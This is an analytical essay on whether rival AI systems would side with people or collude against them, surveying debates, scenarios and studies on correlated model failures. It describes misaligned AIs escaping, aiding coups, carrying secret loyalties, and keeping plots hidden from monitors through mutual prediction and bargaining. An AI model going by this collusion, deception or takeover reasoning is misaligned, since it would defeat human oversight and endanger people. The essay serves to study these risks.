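Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed with much of this. He thought that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in the story, that more time would allow better defences, and that relying on a single dominant AI would be dangerous. His main objection was about who would build the defences. In his scenario, the leading companies buy, partner with or crush their competitors in 2028. Nearly all new technology then comes from misaligned AI systems, which can leave out or weaken whatever might stop them. People also have no loyal AI to put on their phones, because in this ending nobody learns how to make one in time.

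Other commenters on the post disagreed about whether people would notice. Tom Davidson suggested comparing the AI's list of the 50 most promising defences with a list made by human experts. If the AI left out an excellent idea, that would be evidence against it. Kokotajlo replied that experts could also list reforms that would stop OpenAI from gaining unaccountable power, and that people do not treat OpenAI's failure to adopt most of them as proof of bad intent. Lukas Finnveden thought that a company's entire staff could put much more pressure on its AI than a few activists can put on OpenAI. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be different, but he had been imagining managers who trusted the AI and a few worried employees who did not.

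They also disagreed about how large a lead would be too large. Kokotajlo feared that well-meaning AI systems six months behind would lose. He would be more hopeful if several companies were within three months of the leader, but he expected that making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than three months. Davidson thought a six-month gap might be fine, since building physical infrastructure takes years.

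Each could be right about a different kind of attack. If the leader needed two years to build a robot army, a rival six months behind would have 18 months to prepare. If the leader needed only two weeks to break into its rivals' computers, the same rival would have no time to prepare. Defenders would have to prepare for every kind of attack, because a misaligned AI could choose whichever was hardest to stop.

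Even perfect protection against hacking might not keep a country safe. Kokotajlo gives the example of a France whose power grid no superintelligence can hack, but which still has to face robot armies built by the combined industries of the United States and China. He agrees with Buterin that protecting potential victims is better than hunting attackers when both are possible, but says that sometimes only hunting is feasible. For example, societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because it would be impractical for everyone to wear body armour all day. Finnveden suggests that a government might buy AI from several companies for different military units, so that no single system controls the whole army, but he warns that all of those systems might be misaligned.

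Eliezer Yudkowsky made the simpler objection that people rarely build defences in advance. Chatbots had drawn some users into delusions, and he asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk them out of those delusions. His objection applies to Buterin's cheapest proposals as well as the futuristic ones, since most buildings still don't have good air filters, even though installing them doesn't require superintelligence.

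Buterin gives good reasons to doubt that superintelligence would automatically beat any defence. But his argument depends on a second AI that is nearly as capable as the leader and not on its side. He says defence is unrealistic if one party gets very far ahead, which is why he wants AI technology to spread and worries about efforts to help one company or country win the race. He and Kokotajlo therefore agree on much of the theory and disagree mainly about whether such a second AI would exist.

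### One rogue AI against everyone else

The case for rivalry looks stronger if the future economy contains thousands of AI-run firms and many governments with their own AI. Suppose the AI running a shipping company decides to conquer the world. While it secretly buys weapons, its competitors take its customers. The police and the army start with far more weapons and use their own AI to look for such plots. Most firms and states would want to protect their own property, so they would have reason to stop the coup even if none of them cared about people in general.

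Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reach a similar conclusion from their model. A leader with several rivals has to divide its resources between several attacks, and each must succeed before the victim is ready. Each AI may also be unsure whether it is the leader. An AI that might be behind has more reason to defend itself, because a stronger rival could destroy it while it was still preparing its own attack.

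They also ask whether one dominant superintelligence or many would be safer if each new AI had a 10% chance of sharing human values. If one defeated all the others, people would have a 10% chance of a good outcome. If a great many coexisted, about a tenth of them would side with humans, and people might survive by joining a wider coalition. With only five independent systems, the chance that at least one shared human values would be about 41%.

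The higher chance depends on the systems being independent. Abram Demski, another commenter, argued that even hundreds of companies would train their AI systems with similar methods and data. If all five systems turned out well or badly together, the chance would fall back to 10%. A thousand firms that rented copies of three models might amount to only three parties, and the model planning the coup at the shipping company might also be running the police. Having a tenth of the AI systems on the human side would not guarantee people much bargaining power either, since in the voting example a small party can be crucial or irrelevant depending on how the others divide.

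Rules that keep order among AI-run firms might not protect people either. For much of the nineteenth century, English law enforced property rights while giving a wife's earnings to her husband. AI systems could likewise respect one another's property but not people's, at least once they no longer needed people's work or feared their resistance.

### Conflict between AI systems

Rivalry between AI systems could kill people even if no system aimed to. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that humanity could become a "civilian casualty" of a long war between AI systems. People need food, clean air and a tolerable climate, while an AI may need only electricity, working machines and someone or something to repair them. A biological weapon would not directly harm a data centre, though it might kill the engineers who maintain it.

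The risk from a single powerful AI depends mainly on whether its goals turn out to be good, while the risk of war between rival AIs recurs every year. If rivalry brought a 2% chance of a fatal war each year, the total risk would be about 64% over 50 years. It would take about 114 years to reach 90%, the risk from a single AI in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example. If half of all AI systems shared human values, however, a single AI would be the safer choice over any period longer than about 35 years. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer several rivals, but recognise that this depends on how often such conflicts would happen and how long they would last.

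Fear of war can also weaken people's position in a negotiation. AI Futures' *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a scenario from early 2026, changes the story of *AI 2027* so that two American companies are only one month behind OpenBrain. One of them produces Elara-3, an AI that serves people. OpenBrain's misaligned AI escapes, partners with a Chinese one, and gains control of weapons in several countries. The two systems estimate only a 10% chance of taking over, so they offer to leave Earth alone in exchange for three-quarters of the rest of the universe.

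Elara-3 and the US government would probably win a war, but they accept the deal because they care about the people a war would kill. People therefore survive, but with much less than their side's strength might have won them, partly because their opponents are more willing to risk destruction. The scenario's author is more optimistic than his colleagues about how easily companies could build an AI like Elara-3. He also thinks the deal could plausibly collapse into a world war, and says he chose the peaceful version largely because it was easier to model.

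## What it would mean for an AI to be on the human side

Elara-3 sides with people because it cares about them, but an AI could have other reasons to help. It might be following orders, want something in return, or have its own quarrel with the AI that threatens people. All four kinds of ally could behave the same way for years. They would differ once a stronger rival offered them a better deal, such as half the world's computing power for standing aside.

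### Four kinds of ally

An AI that *shares human goals* would want the computing power only to help people, so an ordinary bribe wouldn't work. It might still accept an offer that was good for people, as Elara-3 did to avoid a war. An AI that shared only most human goals would be easier to win over. If it cared about people's health and comfort but not about their right to govern themselves, a rival could promise everyone a long, pleasant life under AI rule. To make such an AI a reliable ally, people need a training method that gives it the right goals, and it must keep those goals in situations that never arose in training.

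An *obedient* AI follows its operators' instructions. A rival's offer doesn't tempt it, so the rival would do better to bribe the operators, or to steal their passwords and give the orders itself. Obedience helps people in general only if the operators are on their side and keep control of the system. The operators must also act quickly. If a rival can disable a power grid in four minutes and the operators need ten to approve a response, an obedient AI will still be waiting for approval when the grid goes down.

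A *trading partner* has other goals and helps in return for something. For example, an AI that wanted to map every star in the galaxy might guard a city's water supply in exchange for telescope time. If a rival also made it an offer, the AI would weigh each offer by how likely that side was to keep its promise. Suppose people promise it 10% of the world's computing power and it is certain they will deliver, while the rival promises 50% but has only a 15% chance of delivering. People's offer is better, because the rival's is worth only 7.5% on average. People therefore need to have something the AI wants, and because a strong rival can usually promise more, their promises need to be more believable than the rival's.

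An *accidental ally* opposes the rival for its own reasons. Suppose an AI defends a power station because its servers run on the electricity. The hospital next door keeps its power too, until the AI moves its servers elsewhere or the rival agrees to leave them alone. This kind of ally helps people only if the rival can't easily settle the conflict and the fighting doesn't kill the people nearby.

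King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* describes researchers' argument that nobody can fully control a sufficiently strong AI, so people should manage misalignment through a diverse collection of systems that balance and correct one another. This proposal could rely heavily on systems that side with humans only by accident. The balance might not last if one system could win over the others by offering them something in return.

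An AI that shares human goals needs the least supervision and payment of the four, but is probably the hardest to build. One hope is that if several companies try, at least one will succeed.

### When models fail together

If five models each have an independent 50% chance of being misaligned, there is about a 3% chance that all five are misaligned, and so a 97% chance that at least one is aligned. If all five are aligned or misaligned together, the chance of at least one aligned model is 50%. The truth could be somewhere in between. Suppose there is an even chance that a shared cause decides the outcome for all five, and that otherwise they are independent. The chance of at least one aligned model is then 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 97%, or about 73%.

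But one aligned model might not be enough. Suppose people need three of the five. If each model has a 50% chance of being aligned, people have a 50% chance of getting three, whether the models fail together or independently. If each has only a 10% chance, people will get three less than 1% of the time when the models are independent, but 10% of the time when they all turn out the same way. Correlation therefore lowers people's chances if one aligned model is enough, but can raise them if people need a majority and each model is unlikely to be aligned.

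A commenter on the forum post *Sufficiently many Godzillas as an alignment strategy* thinks that many people who give a 10% chance of alignment mean that either all AI systems will be aligned or none will. The commenter puts the chance of survival at almost 10% with a single AI and about zero with any mixture of aligned and misaligned ones. Zero seems too pessimistic, since a small party can sometimes hold the balance of power. According to the discussion, misaligned systems would also have a reason to use blackmail in a war with aligned ones, and a threat to kill people does work best against an opponent that cares about them.

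Similar arithmetic applies to the methods companies use to make AI safe. Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that ten methods that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they were perfectly correlated. They compared seven methods with seven conditions that might make them fail, and tentatively concluded that the methods share many weaknesses. One is that a sudden jump in capability could take a system beyond the level at which a method works. Another is the *safety tax*, which is what a company gives up to make a system safe, usually performance. Rival companies under the same commercial pressure may all refuse to accept that loss.

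Demski expected companies to use similar methods and data. A failed training run is very expensive, so a company trying to catch up will tend to use methods that have already worked for a competitor. Models also sometimes train on text that other models wrote, and if AI systems help design their successors, they may pass on their flaws.

### How alike today's models are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also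 found that errors become more similar as capability rises. If alignment failures follow this pattern, the most capable systems will be the least likely to make up for each other's faults.

Some of this agreement isn't surprising, because certain wrong answers are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this by using other models to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. They also measured how similar two models' writing was by compressing their texts together, since texts that share more patterns compress to a smaller file. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure scored 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 for the least similar pairs. So even the least similar pairs failed together more than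 chance would predict, though the excess was modest.

Shared errors can greatly reduce the value of a backup. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study of twelve models and 224 programming problems in which Nogueira and colleagues combined five models' programs by majority vote. The vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

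*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) provides weaker evidence. It found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events. But two people who each give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads will always make the same error, even if they have never met. Good human forecasters would probably also have highly correlated errors. Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one expects from independent models, and on which models and questions one compares.

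Models can also make the same mistakes on an exam without having the same goals. Some studies have tried to compare their values directly. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), ten leading models made almost identical choices across 3,000 everyday dilemmas, with correlations of at least 0.99 between every pair. In *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025), models from the same company gave the same answer only slightly more often than models from different companies (about 77% of the time, compared with 72%).

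Researchers who chose harder cases found larger differences. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) used dilemmas on which models disagreed strongly and found that models from the same company tended to prioritise the same values. Claude models, for instance, consistently favoured ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) pressured models from six companies to act against their trained values and found that they differed in how far they gave way and in what they did instead.

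None of these studies can show whether alignment would fail in every model at once. A misaligned model hiding its goals would answer the questions much as an aligned one would. Even when models aren't hiding anything, their stated values poorly predict their choices. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, the correlation between the two was only 0.32 for the models, and 0.41 for people.

Other experiments examine how models acquire their values. Christian (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied reward models, which score another model's answers during training. Those built on Meta's Llama models leaned towards "agency", roughly achievement and independence, while those built on Google's Gemma models leaned towards "communion", or warmth and connection, even when the rest of the training was identical. Companies that start from different base models might therefore produce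 AIs with different values, which would be less likely to fail in the same way at the same time, but AIs built on the same base may all inherit its faults.

Models can also pass on traits that nobody can see in the training data, an effect called *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment by Cloud and colleagues, who told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers, and it sometimes became fond of cats too.

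Misalignment can spread in a similar way. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, 2026) reports experiments in which it passed from a teacher model to a student model even when the student wrote all the text and the teacher only scored it. It spread more strongly this way than when the student copied the teacher's text.

The risk that such traits will spread between companies is less clear. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), the teacher and student started as the same model, which is usually not true of rival companies' models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that the effect comes from LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model.

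The differences under pressure suggest that five companies' models offer more than a single chance of alignment, but it would be too optimistic to treat them as five independent chances. The evidence is much too weak to say where between 50% and 97% the true figure would lie.

### Whether restraint would be a handicap

Even if one company succeeds, its AI may have to compete with a rival that is willing to lie, steal and let bystanders die. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2019) considers the hopeful possibility that people with similar resources might have an equivalent for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to gain lasting influence. If the rival builds factories to make money, an aligned AI can build factories too, and later use the money for people's benefit.

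An AI that sides with humans would find some of a hostile AI's strategies hard to copy. A hostile AI that doesn't need clean air can threaten to poison it, which an AI that wants people to survive can't do. The hostile AI can also attack without warning, while an aligned AI may need permission or proof before it strikes first.

Wei Dai, a commenter on Christiano's post, sees another problem with AI that defers to its user. If the AI respects people's mistakes, it will do worse than an AI that understands their real goals and pursues them directly. People may also be unable to copy a subtle strategy they don't understand. Christiano replied that the user need not give detailed orders, such as to start a car company. The user could tell the AI to make money and to ensure that the user stays in control of the company and its profits. Dai objected that this gives the AI much more freedom than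 the narrow instructions that were supposed to make it safe. The same difficulty arises in any fast conflict, where narrow orders slow an obedient AI down and the broad orders that let it compete leave more room for misunderstanding.

Computer security already provides a mild example. CSO Online's *When AI safety constrains defenders more than attackers* (2026) reports that many AI systems approved for company use struggle to help security teams rehearse realistic attacks, because the requests look like real attacks. Criminals don't have to use an approved system. Defenders have this handicap partly because the AI can't tell who is asking, so companies could reduce it by checking users' identities and giving defenders fuller access.

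How much a handicap matters depends on each side's starting position and how long the contest lasts. If restraint reduces an AI's growth from 20% a year to 15%, but it starts with twice the resources of a rival growing at 20%, it will stay ahead for about 16 years. If the two start level, it falls behind immediately. Restraint can also bring resources, since people have more reason to trust a restrained AI with their money, data and weapons. An aligned AI with many supporters could plausibly stay competitive in a long economic contest, but it would be in more danger if the outcome depended on who struck first.

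### People on both sides

So far, the discussion has treated "the human side" as a single side. The economist Robin Hanson thinks that people who worry about AI unfairly treat it as a hostile outsider. Carlsmith (2024) examines this charge in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* Hanson expects companies to shape AI systems to fit into human jobs, which would make the systems think and act roughly as people do. He also expects laws and social pressure to restrain AI systems as they restrain people. Finally, he argues that human values will keep changing, so future people may differ from us much more than we imagine.

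Carlsmith thinks Hanson moves too quickly from AI that fits into the economy to AI with human-like values. He also doubts that laws would still protect people if AI systems held most of the physical power. But he takes seriously the point that our descendants might have values we would find horrifying. If so, sharing "human goals" could mean quite different things depending on which humans one has in mind.

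In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Matthew Barnett draws a different lesson from Hanson. Clever people could perhaps defeat everyone else if they joined forces, but they don't, because they have different interests and don't think of themselves as one group. Barnett expects the same of AI systems, so future conflicts may divide along lines other than humans against AIs. An AI trained to catch deception, for example, would have no strong reason to help another AI deceive people just because both are AIs.

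Both sides of a conflict could include people and AI. Suppose an AI escapes from an American company and offers its services to a government under sanctions, which gives it servers and protection. The American government then uses its own AI against the escaped one. Each government may call the other's AI misaligned.

This makes it easier for a dangerous AI to find human allies, and it weakens people's bargaining position. In the earlier voting example, two AI groups had 5 and 4 votes and people had 2, and each had 1/3 of the bargaining power. If people split into two groups with 1 vote each, the stronger AI needs only one of them to win, and its share rises to 1/2. The weaker AI and the two human groups get 1/6 each. People's combined share is still 1/3, but the stronger AI can make the two human groups compete to be its ally.

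Being on the winning side might not save people either. Another commenter, Nick K., replied that Barnett was assuming there would be many reliably aligned AI systems. Without them, AI systems might not unite against people, but the outcome for people could be much the same as if they had. Spain ended up ruling its local allies as well as the Aztecs. Barnett is probably right that "humans against AI" is a poor description of how a conflict would begin. But we can't judge how it would end without knowing whether the winning AI would still have a reason to serve or spare its human partners.

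### AI loyal to a few people

An obedient AI could reject every offer from a rival and still endanger most people. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how a few people, or even one person, might use such AI to seize power. Today even a dictator depends on people who may refuse to cooperate, and replacing them all with obedient AI would end that dependence.

An AI might be openly loyal to one person. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country buys robot soldiers during a crisis and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without deciding which comes first. When the two conflict, the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders. The loyalty could also be secret. A chief executive who had replaced the company's engineers with obedient AI could tell it to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive. That generation would do the same to its successors,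 so all of them would share the loyalty, including some that eventually ran military equipment. A few people might also keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to design weapons or plan a coup.

Better alignment methods can make this danger worse. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that nobody can reliably use a very powerful AI to dominate others unless it does what they want. Many of the methods that prevent an AI from pursuing its own goals therefore also make it more useful to a would-be dictator. They think that methods without this drawback are possible in principle, but that good governance will be essential too.

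Forethought wants companies to train AI to follow the law and refuse to help insert secret loyalties, and wants independent groups to test whether it does. Like Finnveden, it favours buying military AI from several suppliers. It also says no single person should direct enough of this AI to stage a coup. Using several suppliers would give no protection if one group had secretly compromised them all.

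The plotters could also be wrong about whose side their AI is on. Forethought notes that if the AI were secretly misaligned, a coup might succeed at first, but the AI systems might then take power from the plotters.

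## Whether AI systems with different goals would ally with one another or with people

Suppose three companies each run a very capable AI, all three are misaligned in different ways, and people ask each one to watch the other two. None of the AIs cares about people or about the other AIs. One that finds the others plotting could report them and collect a reward, or it could join in. Some researchers think people could arrange for at least one to report. Others expect the three to overthrow people together and settle their differences afterwards. The two groups disagree mostly about whether a misaligned AI would find it easier to make a deal with people or with other AIs.

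### The case for an alliance against people

Thane Ruthenis (2023), who writes about AI alignment, expects misaligned AI systems to ally against people. In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, he imagines several such systems of similar ability, which people try to turn against one another. People decide where each system runs and what it gains by betraying another, but Ruthenis thinks they would still lose, because the AI systems face a common obstacle and can communicate, predict one another and divide what they win.

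Even AI systems that are complete rivals can have a reason to work together against people, who own the resources the systems want and can switch the systems off. Suppose two systems each want to control the whole universe, and each values that at 1 and any other outcome at 0. If people shut both down, each gets 0. If the two defeat people and then toss a coin for the universe, each gets 0.5 on average.

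But an AI could ally with people against its rival. If that gave it a 60% chance of getting what it wanted, it would prefer people as partners. A common obstacle gives AI systems a reason to consider plotting together, but whether they do depends on their other options.

Ruthenis thinks communication makes the plot the better option. He imagines a member of a pre-industrial tribe whose land two hostile industrial nations want to colonise. She offers to guide one nation to the resources it wants and lead its rival into a trap. The nation takes the offer seriously, but its diplomats meet their rivals many times before they meet her again. They hint at the offer to gain an advantage in another negotiation, which makes the rivals suspicious and the trap harder to set. Then the rivals make a better offer. The two nations hate each other more than they hate the tribe, but they divide its land because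 they can bargain with each other faster and about more things. AI systems would have a similar advantage if they exchanged thousands of proposals while a human committee was reading one.

Some historical cases went the other way, at least for a time. In the early eighteenth century, the Iroquois Confederacy in North America gained trade goods and concessions by staying neutral between Britain and France, each of which feared that the Iroquois would join the other. Easy communication between British and French diplomats did not end their rivalry. The Iroquois lost most of their bargaining power after Britain drove France out of Canada.

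Yudkowsky made a claim like Ruthenis's in an exchange with Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. He said superintelligences might well keep a balance of power among themselves, but that people would have no place in it. D'Angelo answered that one could argue something similar about lawyers. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer in a small town may see each other every week and a particular defendant only once, and they share jargon the defendant doesn't understand, but they still usually oppose each other in court. However, a lawyer who secretly works for the other side can lose the right to practise, and lawyers could not overthrow the courts even if they all joined forces. The comparison therefore gives hope only while people can punish AI systems that collude.

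### Cooperation without an agreement

AI systems might cooperate even if people prevented them from communicating. Ruthenis gives the example of two criminals who have agreed to tell the police that they were in a café. The police question them separately and ask what they ate. If the two know each other well, each can guess what the other will say, and their answers match although they never discussed food. If they know each other even better, each can guess which alibi the other would choose. A third accomplice, whom they hardly know, tells a different story because he and the other two cannot predict each other. He gets caught, although they did not mean to betray him.

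Ruthenis expects superintelligent systems to be able to predict one another in this way. Poor reasoners make different mistakes, but a given goal in a given situation has a best course of action, so reasoners should become more alike as they improve. One system could then predict another's actions by working out what it would do in the same position. People could not predict a superintelligence this way, so they would be in the position of the third accomplice.

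A simple game shows how such predictions could keep a plot secret. Two AI systems each choose whether to stay silent about the plot or report it to people. The table gives the value of each outcome to the system making the choice.

| | The other stays silent | The other reports |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 3 | 0 |
| Report | 4 | 1 |

Whatever the other system does, reporting is worth one point more than silence, so it seems that both should report. But suppose each system thinks the other will make the same choice as it does with probability p. The average values are then

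staying silent = 3p

reporting = p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 3p

and silence is better whenever p is above 2/3. Two copies of one model in the same situation might expect to match 99% of the time. Silence would then be worth 2.97 and reporting only 1.03. Two models from different companies might expect to match only 60% of the time, and they would do better to report, by 2.2 to 1.8.

Philosophers disagree about whether this is good reasoning, because one system's choice does not cause the other's. A system that considered only the effects of its choice would report the other, even if the other were an exact copy of itself. Nobody knows which way of reasoning very capable AI systems would adopt.

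People could also raise the table's reward for being the only one to report. If it rose from 4 to 7, silence would be better only when p was above 78%. With a reward of 100, p would have to be above 98%. Higher rewards could therefore lead merely similar systems to report, but they would have little effect on near-perfect copies.

Two systems that both reason well may still choose differently if their situations differ. Two chess grandmasters largely agree about which moves are strong, and each uses that knowledge to try to beat the other. Ruthenis answers that a system planning to feign cooperation and then cheat would realise that its equals had thought of the same plan. None of them could then trust the others, and all would be worse off, so he expects them to settle on honest cooperation. This argument is strongest when the systems are in almost the same position. A system that expects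 to be twice as strong as its partners next year, or that has a pardon they lack, faces a different decision from theirs, so it can't predict their choices just by asking what it would do.

### Dividing the gains

Ruthenis suggests that the victorious AI systems could build a joint successor whose goals were a weighted mixture of their own, and hand all their resources to it. Consensus-1, the AI that kills nearly everyone in *AI 2027*, is a successor of this kind. Each system would need to check that the successor had the agreed goals, so the systems would first have to solve the alignment problem for themselves. Ruthenis thinks superintelligent systems probably could.

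In his scenario, people have not solved it, so they could not check whether a successor included their goals. The AI systems could teach them how but would gain nothing from doing so, since every extra party to the deal would take a share.

Choosing the mixture would be harder than it sounds. Suppose one AI wants maps of stars and another wants mathematical proofs, and they build a successor that values one map as much as one proof. If a proof takes fewer resources to produce than a map, the successor will put all its resources into proofs. The AI that wants maps would do better to insist on a fixed share of the resources for maps. Superintelligent systems would surely notice this problem, but they would still have to negotiate a solution. Ruthenis also accepts that each AI might try to sabotage the successor in its own favour while they build it, but he says that people sometimes agree on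 treaties despite similar temptations, and he expects AI systems to do at least as well.

The plotters also could not build the successor while people were still watching, so each would have to risk joining the plot before it had any guarantee of a share.

### Drexler's case against collusion

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks people can design AI systems so that collusion fails. He recalls that Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, urged him to publish the idea around 1990. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), he argues that people can have superhuman AI without building a few all-purpose agents. To plan a new railway, for example, some AI systems could compete to propose routes and others to find faults in them. People would choose a route, specialised agents would carry out small parts of the work, and further systems would check the spending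 and the results. Each part could be far better than any person at its job without needing to be trustworthy.

Drexler lists six conditions that affect how easily systems can collude.

| | Collusion is easier | Collusion is harder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| If one system refuses | The plot continues | The plot fails |
| Histories and aims | Similar | Different or opposed |
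| Communication | Any system can contact any other | Only a few limited channels |
| Decisions | Repeated and visible to the others | Made once and mostly hidden |
| Knowledge of the situation | Shared | Each system knows only a part |

Plotters can cooperate more easily over repeated decisions, because each can reward partners that kept to the deal and punish those that broke it. Companies that secretly fix prices keep one another in line this way. If every question goes to a fresh copy of a model with no memory of earlier ones, the copies have no record of which ones kept to a deal. Limited knowledge also makes plotting riskier. A system that sees only the design of one railway bridge may not know whether the other critics would support a lie about it, or even whether anyone will build the bridge.

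Drexler thinks engineers already have ordinary reasons to choose conditions that make collusion harder, because competing proposals lead to better answers and independent critics catch mistakes as well as collusion. If he is right, people could use even systems they don't trust to help solve problems in AI safety.

Having many systems helps prevent a plot only if the plot needs nearly all of them. Suppose each system independently has a 10% chance of being willing to join, and the unwilling ones do nothing. The chance that a plot can go ahead is 0.1% if it needs all three members of a team of three, but 99.8% if it needs any three of a hundred systems. One of Drexler's readers pointed out that dictators keep their inner circles small because a rebel in a large circle can more easily find enough supporters. A safe design must therefore let a single critic stop a dangerous plan, since adding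 more systems without that safeguard could make matters worse.

If people ask ten copies of a model the same question under the same conditions, they may get the same lie ten times. Drexler accepts that people must sometimes treat many copies as a single source. He thinks restrictions can still work on copies, because even identical systems cannot act together on new information that only one of them has.

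His claim is also narrow. He argues only that collusion between very capable systems is not inevitable, so he needs just one design in which they don't collude, and a reader who describes a design that fails has not refuted him. But people's safety depends on the designs that companies actually use. Another reader doubted that anyone could do much to limit communication between models working on the internet, where most of the commercial value is. The agents that companies use in 2026 often work for hours or days, go online and hand tasks to one another. These features make them useful but also bring them closer to the conditions in which collusion is easier.

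### Whether stronger systems would stay divided

Yudkowsky replied to Drexler that if 20 systems much smarter than people would all gain by cooperating, it would be arrogant to expect people to stop them. The systems might find a strategy no person had thought of. Or each might estimate how likely the others were to cooperate, and cooperate if the chance was high enough. He did not claim that anyone could prove this. He said that some possible group of 20 superintelligences would contain a traitor, though its treachery might not help people.

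He was also willing to believe that people could obtain relatively weak AI systems that failed to cooperate with one another, but he asked what people could do with them to prevent stronger systems from destroying the world six months later. He worries that any AI strong enough to protect people will also be strong enough to unite with other AI systems against them.

Drexler agreed that this was the key question. He answered that systems Yudkowsky would call weak could still be excellent at engineering, planning and testing defences, as long as each task had a limited scope. People could use them to build strong defences before more dangerous systems existed. Because the defenders would move first and have far more resources, a later superintelligence's plans would have little effect.

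This plan works only if AI systems can build good defences before they can unite despite people's precautions. AI's record up to late 2026 gives Drexler some support, because AI systems have become much better at programming than at exercising judgement on long projects. But his plan has the same practical difficulty as Buterin's, since somebody has to pay for the defences and install them in time. Companies could fix a lot of software in six months, but they could not rebuild many power stations.

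Yudkowsky also objected to using AI systems to catch one another lying, because a system that does this well has to think about deception and how other AI systems behave, and the same knowledge would help it plot. He would prefer a single AI that worked on one engineering problem and had an alarm that went off if it began to think about minds, although he expected even this to fail. His preference is hard to follow in practice because general-purpose models already learn about deception from the text they train on. A company that uses these models still faces the danger even if it doesn't use them to check one another.

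### Why an AI might inform on the others

In July 2025, commenters on Kokotajlo's reply to Buterin argued about whether a misaligned AI would betray a plot. Finnveden feared that even military AI systems from several companies might overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils. Tom Davidson asked why they would work with one another rather than with some group of people. If even one misaligned AI sided with people, it could inform on the others, and people could openly offer it a deal.

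Finnveden favoured offering such deals but doubted they would reliably prevent a takeover by AI systems that were far smarter than people, were in use everywhere and sought a lot of resources. He thought the systems would probably find some way to communicate. Davidson agreed, but said this would at best make them as good at communicating with one another as with people, so neither side would have an advantage.

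Davidson may be underestimating the AI systems here. Ruthenis's colonisers could talk to the tribe too, but they bargained much more effectively with each other. On the other hand, plotters have to keep their conversations secret and risk exposure whenever they approach a possible new member, whereas a government can announce an offer to every AI at once.

Davidson thought people had an advantage over plotting AIs in earning trust. People can make promises through legal institutions that they intend to keep, while the plotters' plan requires them to lie and break the law. An AI invited to join a plot learns that the AI inviting it is willing to deceive its partners. Davidson compared the plotters to revolutionaries, who often turn on one another once they have undermined the rule of law, and to countries that suffer one coup after another. He was not certain, because superintelligent systems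 might invent a method of binding themselves to promises, one that people would not know about or would refuse to use.

Finnveden answered that the plotters would not have to rely on promises, because they could try to ensure that each still had bargaining power after the takeover. For instance, one might control the power stations, another the chip factories and a third the robots, so that each needed the others. Davidson pointed out that people could make similar arrangements with an AI partner. Finnveden thought this would be difficult without a government's support, because a few private individuals could not easily give an AI legal rights that nobody would later take away, or the means to penalize people heavily if they broke their word.

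The plotters' arrangement might not be stable either. Suppose three AI systems each hold a third of everything after the takeover, and any two could defeat the third. Two could then attack the other and split its share, leaving each with half. The threatened system might offer one attacker 60% to change sides, and the attacker left out could then make its own offer. Whatever the division, some pair could gain by attacking the third system. The peace would last only if a system could do serious damage even when outnumbered, or if fighting destroyed more than the winners would gain. An AI that foresaw this would have less reason to join the plot, especially if it expected to be the weakest member.

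Finnveden also worried that people would never make a good enough offer. He thought there was a less than 50% chance that they would credibly offer AI systems a large percentage of all future resources, even if doing so could prevent a takeover. He considered whether AI systems might handle their own deals just as badly. His first answer was that companies would keep making AI smarter until it stopped making such mistakes.

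Davidson accepted that superintelligent systems would eventually become competent enough to make useful deals, while people might not. But he noted that a few people could make a credible offer of payment without the agreement of humanity as a whole. The payment could also be small if the AI gained little from extra resources beyond a certain amount, whereas Finnveden had been thinking of AI systems that always wanted much more.

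A commenter called GideonF suggested a much larger reward. If there were three misaligned superintelligences, people might offer one of them 80% of the reachable universe for defeating the other two. If the three conspired and split the gains equally, each would get only a third. Even if the conspiracy were certain to succeed, people's offer would be better as long as the AI saw at least a 42% chance that they would keep their promise, because 80% × 0.42 is about a third. If the conspiracy had only an even chance of success, 21% would be enough.

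If more AIs joined a conspiracy, a smaller offer from people could persuade one of them to inform on the others. If 20 AIs split the gains equally, each would get 5%. An offer of 10% would be worth just as much to an AI that saw a 50% chance of people keeping their word. A larger conspiracy therefore has more members who might inform, and each has less to lose by doing so.

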